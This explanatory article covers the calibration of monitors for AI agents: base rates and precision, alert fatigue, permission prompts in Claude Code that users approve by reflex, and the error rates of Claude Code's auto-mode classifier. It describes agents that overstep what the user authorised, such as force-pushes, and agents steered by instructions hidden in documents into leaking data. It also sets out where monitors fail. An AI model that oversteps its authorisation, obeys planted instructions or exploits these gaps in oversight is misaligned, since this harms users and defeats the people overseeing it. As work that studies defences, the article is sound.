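# Over-monitoring and under-monitoring in AI oversight, and how monitors are calibrated

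## Two ways a monitor fails, and the arithmetic of alerts

A monitor is a person, a program or an AI model that examines an AI system's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags those that look suspect. Monitors matter most for AI agents, which are systems built on large language models that carry out tasks such as running code, sending email, moving files or making payments, with little human involvement in each step. An agent can do damage by mistake, by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, or by following instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or email (indirect prompt injection). Nobody can check every action by hand, so developers use monitors to pick out the few that need a closer look.

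Depending on the system, a monitor that flags an action may block it, hold it until a person approves it, or let it run and add a record to a queue for later review. A flag that leads to any of these responses is an alert, and the harm from a mistaken alert depends on the response. A mistaken block stops legitimate work, an unnecessary approval request interrupts someone, and an unnecessary queue entry takes up a reviewer's time. Queues disrupt users least, but a harmful action, such as an unauthorized money transfer, may be complete before anyone reads the record.

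Over-monitoring means flagging or asking so often that alerts lose their effect or legitimate activity is hindered too much. Under-monitoring means failing to look at, flag or act on enough of the harmful cases. It often leads to false assurance, where people trust a monitor's silence more than its ability to detect harm justifies. One system can do both, because people who get too many false alerts overlook the real ones. For example, users approve permission prompts without reading them, and warnings went unheeded before the breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Network security faced the same problem long ago. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless.

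### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Take an invented company whose agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day. Of these, 100 are harmful. The staff can review 500 alerts a day, and the company has to choose between two monitors. Monitor A flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Monitor B flags only 60% of the harmful actions, but 0.04% of the harmless ones. Every action ends up in one of four cells:

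| | The monitor raises an alert | The monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** (100 a day) | True positive: 90 with A, 60 with B | False negative, or miss: 10 with A, 40 with B |
| **Harmless action** (999,900 a day) | False positive, or false alarm: 9,999 with A, 400 with B | True negative: 989,901 with A, 999,500 with B |

The detection rate (also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, which is 90% for A. The remaining 10% is the miss rate, or false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so a developer can measure it on test cases already known to be harmful or harmless, in any proportion.

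Precision is the share of alerts that flag actual harm, calculated down a column. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. Here the base rate is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

Monitor A raises 10,089 alerts a day, of which 90 are real, so its precision is 0.9%. The staff can read 500 of them, about 5%, and if they pick at random they will find four or five harmful actions. Monitor B is less sensitive and raises about 460 alerts a day, of which 60 are real, a precision of 13%. The staff can read them all and find 60 harmful actions, roughly thirteen times as many as with Monitor A. This assumes for now that a reviewer who opens a real alert recognises it.

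A needs more reviewers. The staff would have to read about 6,700 of A's alerts a day to find 60 harmful actions, and A's higher detection rate becomes an advantage only when they can read more than that.

Accuracy, the share of all cases a monitor gets right, doesn't help in choosing between A and B. A is right about 99.0% of the time and B about 99.96%, but a monitor that never raises an alert is right 99.99% of the time.

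### Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

Axelsson made the argument behind these figures in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which is about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. He begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess much higher because they neglect how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

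With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, 1 − b is close to 1, and precision depends mainly on f. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 reaches a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. If it catches them all but has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, with a hundred false alarms a day and two real ones. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Several of the detectors whose published results he compared had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than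 his scenario allowed.

He acknowledged that he had less evidence for the human part of his argument. No one had run experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships, and judged that most people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. He also cited old security lore that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to its false alarms.

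The constraint still applies. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) calls it a primary driver of alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention as alerts, most of them false, pile up. The paper cites a measurement from one large operations centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were traced to real attacks.

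For monitors of AI agents, the closest measurement comes from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), which tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends and score whether an attacker hijacked the session. One detector, a simple statistical model trained on a synthetic benchmark called AgentDrift, flagged 77% of the hijacked sessions and 19% of the others. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, this detector flags 203 out of 1,000 sessions, and about 15 of those flags are real.

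Using a language model as the monitor did not solve this problem. Abbasi and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it flagged 87% of hijacked sessions on AgentDrift and 31% of the rest, for a precision of 5.4% at the same 2% attack rate. On recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the same monitor flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions, and its precision was 32%, with a wide margin of error (20% to 59%). One monitor's precision can therefore differ about sixfold between two test sets at the same attack rate, so a company would have to test the monitor on its own traffic to know what precision to expect. The 2% attack rate is also an assumption, and real rates may well be lower, which would reduce precision further.

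Part of the variation comes from differences among the harmless sessions. The simple detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", meaning harmless sessions that resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues found that precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the mix of the two. An agent that does a lot of unusual but legitimate work will therefore set off far more false alarms than one that does routine work.

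Published test results seldom show any of this. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which studies detectors of agents' task failures, is unusually explicit about how the share affects precision. Precision on its test set was about 0.97 to 0.99, but 144 of the 165 runs were failures. A detector that catches 63% of failures at a 10% false positive rate has an expected precision of 0.25 if one run in twenty fails, and 0.06 if one in a hundred does.

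The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability that a safe sequence trips the alarm at any step. If each step of a harmless fifty-step task had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about 40% of such tasks would trigger at least one. AlignmentCheck flags a session as soon as it flags one step, which may partly explain why it flags so many harmless sessions.

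The absence of an alert needs to be interpreted as carefully as an alert. Axelsson observed that when intrusions are rare, the probability that all is well, given that no alarm has sounded, is close to 1 almost regardless of how good the detector is. In the invented company, an action that Monitor B passes has a 99.996% chance of being harmless, compared with 99.99% for an action picked with no monitor at all. A better test is how likely the monitor would have been to raise no alert if harmful actions had occurred. Had there been three, B would have missed all of them about 6% of the time, provided that its misses are independent. They may well not be, because an attacker who finds one trick that the monitor cannot detect can use it repeatedly without triggering an alert.

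### Moving the threshold

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection, plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the monitor flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everything and both are 100%. A monitor that flags cases at random lies on the straight line between these points. A useful monitor's curve bows above that line, and the more it bows, the better the monitor separates harmful cases from harmless ones.

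Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The simple detector that produced 188 false alerts for 15 real ones still had an AUROC of 0.879, because the AUROC does not depend on the base rate and averages over the whole width of the graph, most of which no operator could use. Monitors A and B both sit in the leftmost hundredth of that width. A monitor's practical usefulness depends on the curve in this region, where two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly.

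*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives an idea of how differently current models balance misses against false alarms when nobody sets a threshold for them. The models read the early, innocent-looking steps of an agent's plan and predict whether the plan will end in an unethical act. The precision figures assume that 8% of cases are bad, a rate borrowed from studies of malicious user queries because nobody has a good figure for misbehaving agents. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical plans, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 missed 31% but raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. None of the seven models compared had both a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, a standard the paper describes as lenient. The plans are synthetic, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real agents.

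*Structural Baselines* recommends setting the threshold by starting from the number of alerts that the operations team can handle. Monitor B could be Monitor A with its threshold raised until the daily alerts fall below 500. In that case, the company could get the same result without changing the threshold. If staff read A's alerts from the highest score downward, the first 460 would be B's alerts, and they would find the same 60 harmful actions. A does badly because staff read its alerts at random. With some monitors, though, staff have little choice but to read at random, because the monitor returns only yes or no, or a score so coarse that thousands of alerts tie. Other methods pick a threshold with a statistical guarantee on one of the two error rates.

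### What each error costs

How many alerts a team should have the capacity to read depends on how bad the consequences of each error are. Elkan (2001) worked out the standard rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Ling and Sheng (2008) retrace it step by step in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*.

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the monitor flags the action, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper course when

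(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

and collecting the terms in p turns this into

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so it can be right to flag an action that is almost certainly fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a very large card payment even though the customer is most likely genuine.

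The rule needs true probabilities, but a monitor's score is rarely a true probability. Developers often train monitors on sets in which half the cases are harmful. A score of 0.9 from such a monitor means nine-to-one odds of harm only if half of all real cases are harmful too. Elkan proved a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. At the invented company's base rate of 0.01%, a score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 0.09%, which is below the example's threshold of 0.1%, so the action would pass despite its high score. Ling and Sheng avoid this problem by trying many thresholds on test data, adding up the losses from errors at each, and keeping the threshold with the lowest total. Their method only needs the scores to rank cases well, but the test data must still reflect the real base rate, or the totals must be corrected for it.

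*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini models to catch malicious requests. Its authors chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They gave false positives on benign prompts ten times the weight of misses and 25 times the weight of false positives on hard negatives, because attacks are rare and they wanted the probes to almost never flag an ordinary prompt as malicious.

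Those weights apply to error rates rather than individual errors, so a larger weight on the false positive rate doesn't mean that a single false alarm counts for more than a single miss. If one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, one percentage point on the false positive rate affects 9,999 times as many prompts as one point on the miss rate. Weighting the false positive rate tenfold therefore treats a single miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a single false alarm. Anyone comparing two developers' stated priorities has to check whether each developer's weights apply to rates or to individual errors.

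Both costs are hard to know. Elkan pointed out that a cost need not be money and can differ from case to case. For example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment. Costs vary far more with AI agents, since one miss may let an agent delete a scratch file and another may let it leak a customer database. The people in that database bear much of the loss but have no say in where the threshold is set. Serious misses are also rare, so there is little experience to use in estimating their cost.

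The harm from a false alarm depends on how busy the reviewers are, so it is harder to estimate than the price of their time suggests. When they have time to spare, a false alarm takes a few minutes to review. Once the queue is full, each one may keep them from seeing a real alert, and it also leads them to expect that alerts are usually false.

Switching from B to A flags 30 more harmful actions and adds 9,599 false alarms, about 320 for each additional harmful action. Under the rule, A is therefore the better monitor if a miss is more than 320 times as bad as a false alarm, but only if somebody reads all 10,089 alerts. With 500 reviews a day and no useful ranking of the alerts, B remains better no matter how bad a miss is. A company that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm has a reason to hire more reviewers, but lowering the threshold before they start would make things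 worse.

### From a harmful action to a response in time

A flag prevents nothing on its own. The quantity that matters is the end-to-end detection rate, the share of harmful cases that the monitor examines and flags, and that a person then reviews, recognises and acts on in time. It is a product:

end-to-end rate = coverage × detection rate × share of alerts reviewed × reviewer's hit rate × share acted on in time

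Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor examines. The reviewer's hit rate is the share of opened real alerts that the reviewer recognises as real. The table shows the product for A and B under the generous assumptions used so far, and then for B in a more ordinary company, with figures invented for illustration.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor B, less ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 80% |
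| Detection rate | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of alerts reviewed | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Reviewer's hit rate | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Share acted on in time | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| **End-to-end rate** | **4.5%** | **60%** | **27%** |

A product of shares can't exceed its smallest factor. For A, the smallest is the 5% of alerts that anyone reads, so work on the other factors is close to useless. Raising A's detection rate from 90% to 100% would help the staff find, on average, one more harmful action every two days. Halving its false positive rate or doubling the number of reviewers would raise the number they find per day from between four and five to nearly nine. In the less ideal company, no factor is disastrous and each step looks tolerable to whoever runs it, but almost three quarters of the harmful actions still get through.

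The product is correct only if each factor is measured on the harmful cases that remain after the previous step. Coverage is the easiest factor to get wrong, because a monitor that examines 80% of all activity examines 80% of the harm only if harm is spread evenly. An attacker who learns which channel is unmonitored will use that one.

The factors also affect each other. A lower threshold raises the detection rate but reduces the share of alerts that staff can read. It probably also reduces the hit rate, since only one in every 112 alerts in A's queue is real. A developer who measures the hit rate in a short trial, with fresh reviewers and a test set in which half the cases are attacks, will overestimate it.

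A monitor that blocks actions by itself needs no reviewer, so the last three factors rise to nearly 100%. However, its false alarms then interrupt legitimate work. Monitor A would stop 9,999 harmless actions a day, and Monitor B would stop 400.

Most test results do not measure how early a monitor catches a problem, so timing is easy to overlook. Abbasi and colleagues say that their detectors audit finished sessions, so their detection rates count hijackings identified afterwards, not actions prevented. Such an audit can still limit the damage and stop the next attack, but it cannot undo an action such as sending an email. Deciding earlier can reduce accuracy. The models in *PreAct-Bench* predicted an unethical act less well from the first 40% of the steps leading up to it than from all of them.

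## Permission prompts that users approve without reading

A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer. Before riskier steps, many agents stop and show a permission prompt, which displays the proposed action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before running commands or modifying files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

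When a system asks permission for every command, nothing runs until the user agrees, so a refusal never comes too late, and the user knows what the agent was supposed to do. But the system flags harmless commands as well as harmful ones, so its detection rate and false positive rate are both 100%, and its precision equals the base rate of harmful commands. Whether a harmful command gets through therefore depends entirely on the user's hit rate, which is the share of harmful commands they refuse.

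The user also has a lot to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a user gave about four instructions in a typical session, and that each instruction set off around ten actions on average. That makes about forty actions a session, though not all of them need permission.

### Approval rates and ways around the prompts

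In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues that many users approve prompts by reflex. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads every line and refuses only the harmful commands will approve 99.9% of prompts. Users refuse 3%, more than that reviewer would, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it seems, because users may reject a perfectly safe plan they dislike just to get a better one. Still, the 39% does suggest that users push back when they have a view on the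 question.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad, since the agent can write any script and run it. 62% of users had either turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The approval rate excludes the actions these users allowed in advance, because no prompt appeared.

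*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. Because the reports cover only accidents, they cannot show how often automatic approval causes no harm.

Two surveys are consistent with the usage data. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said that they often approve at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and outside tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% still said that they often approve at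 least one type of action this way. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so than those who knew of none (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners similar questions. About 48% said that they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said that they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so much of the skimming may be sensible triage, which would be reassuring if people did notice the dangerous requests.

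### The study with 1,053 testers

To test whether users would approve a dangerous command, Anthropic used a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

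The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier (here, an AI model that judges each proposed action) takes over the user's decisions. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

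| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed, where their refusals were most needed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6. Some commands were apparently hard for both, which means that adding a human check behind an automated one can stop fewer commands than you would expect from their separate detection rates.

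The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue would produce this decline, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them early on too. Perhaps the testers already had a habit of clicking through prompts, or did not recognise the danger. Something other than fatigue could also explain the decline, since Anthropic does not state that the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

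A rough guess from these figures is that users stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall. This assumes that prompts are off in a quarter of sessions, that dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, and that users catch 13.6% of them when prompts are on. Allow-rules would lower the overall rate. Most of the dangerous commands that get through appear in a prompt that the user could have refused.

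### Whether real users do better

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something broke. Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention in a controlled environment, so real users may well catch more than 13.6%. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful. Higher stakes don't guarantee care. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who work on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did, for six of seven types of action.

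It is also unclear how much the testers knew. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers", but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, as reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). The difference matters because someone who doesn't understand a command won't spot a problem with it by reading more carefully.

Anthropic also has a stake in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several of its plans, and its *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic does not say who chose the dangerous commands, and choosing commands that the classifier was good at catching would widen the gap. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals,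 but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which come from a separate evaluation.

The most serious omission is the testers' false positive rate. Someone who refuses every prompt catches 100% of the dangerous ones, so a detection rate alone doesn't show whether testers judged poorly or were reluctant to refuse anything. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, which suggests that people refuse few harmless commands, but those users are different people from the testers and do different work.

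Two academic experiments measured both rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 approved or refused each action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action.

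| | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 7 in 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 in 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |

People can evidently do much better than 13.6%, but these conditions were easy. Bad requests were common, sessions were short, and judging requests was the whole task rather than an interruption to other work. Some of the bad requests in Yan's study were also ones a user might not mind, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the group approved. Anthropic's figure, despite its source, is probably more accurate for a developer on the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

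Users can also approve actions they don't want when they read the prompt carefully. In one case that Hossain and colleagues describe, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so even a careful reader would approve.

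Better prompts reduced approvals of harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut the approval rate from 55% to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps cut it to 33%. When the same facts were rearranged around a short statement of the combined consequence, the rate was 24%, although that last drop was small enough to be chance. Between the first version of the prompt and the last, approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 92% to 86%, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. At that pace, someone who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

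### Interruptions in place of approvals

Users who no longer approve each action may be supervising in some other way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions auto-approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

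This is a plausible description of how people work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But the description is much weaker as evidence that people catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). The other leading reasons were that the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Similarly, 65% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky command.

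The trends in automatic approval and interruptions may be unrelated. Anthropic plots each separately against experience and doesn't give the interruption rate for sessions with automatic approval, which would show whether one was replacing the other. It acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that part of the shift may reflect the product's default settings. It also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the output before release.

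Interruptions can also come too late. A permission prompt holds the command until the user answers, but someone watching the output has to react before the command finishes. They have time to stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but they are unlikely to catch a deletion that takes less than a second.

### Fewer and larger decisions

If people ignore frequent small questions but argue with plans, it seems natural to ask them fewer, larger questions. This would fit how users already divide the work with AI. According to Anthropic, they make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from that conclusion, but the tester study offers some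 support for it.

Yan tested one version of the remedy and found that people who saw fewer prompts were not more careful with them. A group of 35 set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most actions through prompts, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw there, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan put the last recruits in the rules group instead of assigning people at random, and a session of 18 actions is too short to reveal much about fatigue.

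If users instead make the decision at the end of the task, they can miss faults in the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily spotted faults that made a visible check fail. When nothing failed visibly, they often missed the fault but remained highly confident, in some cases because they had run only generic checks. Users who approve a plan at the start can't review instructions that the agent picks up from a web page halfway through.

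Permission prompts therefore seem most useful for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At forty actions a session, that rate would produce about one prompt every three sessions, few enough that a user could spend half a minute on each. The estimate relies on Claude's own reading of the records, and those agents were not all coding agents, so the real number could be quite different. Something also has to identify irreversible actions before they run, and the user gets no prompt for any it misses.

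## The classifier that replaced the prompts in Claude Code

In auto mode, a classifier replaces the user's approvals, allowing or blocking each action before it runs. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default for terminal sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, so for many users the classifier is now the main check on what the agent does. Because the classifier blocks actions itself and leaves no alerts in a queue, the end-to-end detection rate is the share of harmful actions that reach it multiplied by the share of those that it blocks.

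### The path of an action

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that open a file or search the code. Users can add allow-rules, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier. Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing down routine coding, and developers can review these edits through version control. If the agent writes a harmful script there, the classifier is supposed to judge the script's contents when the agent tries to run it.

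Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In March 2026 the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a special prompt, and it worked in two stages. In stage 1, the model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, and is told to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model gets the same input again in stage 2 but is told to reason carefully before answering, and the action is blocked only if the answer is still yes. Most actions pass stage 1, so only a few need the slower and more expensive reasoning.

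The prompt contains more than twenty block rules for actions such as irreversibly destroying data, turning off logging and sending internal data outside the company. It also lists narrow exceptions, such as installing software already listed as a project dependency. After checking the rules and exceptions, the classifier considers whether the user authorised the action. It must treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

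The default settings cause some false alarms. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier at first treats only the working folder and the online repositories linked to it as trusted. It may block an agent from writing to the team's own cloud storage until someone adds that storage to the settings.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's arguments

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the exact commands the agent wants to run. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. For instance, the agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

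Claude Code also removes the results of earlier tool calls, such as the text of a web page, from what the classifier reads. Outsiders can plant instructions in these results, and the classifier can't be misled by instructions it never reads. It can usually judge an action without this text. For example, if an agent tries to send passwords to an unknown address, the user hasn't authorised it, whatever the web page said. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent, but doesn't block anything.

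The classifier did worse on a test set of real cases when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. When Anthropic showed it only tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The agent may have found that job by looking up the user's jobs, or it may have guessed. The record the classifier reads looks the same in both cases.

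A similar problem arises when an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent. In the second agent's record, the first agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so everything looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the record still shows that an agent chose it. It also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, when it can only attach a warning to the results.

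### Error rates at each stage

In March 2026, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. It measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
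|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1 alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 1 alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 real calls. Stage 2 released about 810 of these and left 40 blocked. But it also released about one in nine of the overeager actions and one in 25 of the leaks that stage 1 had caught. Stage 2 checks only the calls that stage 1 flagged, so it can't catch anything that stage 1 missed.

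Without stage 2, auto mode would be close to unusable. In a session with forty checked actions, stage 1 alone would block at least one harmless action about 97% of the time, if its errors were independent. With both stages, the figure is about 15%. Stage 2 also improves precision. If one checked action in 1,000 is overeager, about 1% of the actions stage 1 flags are overeager, compared with 17% of those blocked after both stages.

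The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 cases. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the sample suggests that the classifier catches most actions of this kind but is too small to show whether it misses one in ten or one in four. There are also fewer than three cases for each block rule, far too few to show which kinds of action the classifier handles badly. The synthetic leaks give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but they may not resemble the leaks an agent would cause in real work.

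These intervals account only for chance, and the real miss rate on overeager actions could be higher. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune stage 1 and compare designs, and a classifier often does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would otherwise do. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who run the agent with no checks, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review that carefully.

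### When the classifier sees the danger but misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried changing the prompt to fix this but found no version that did more good than harm.

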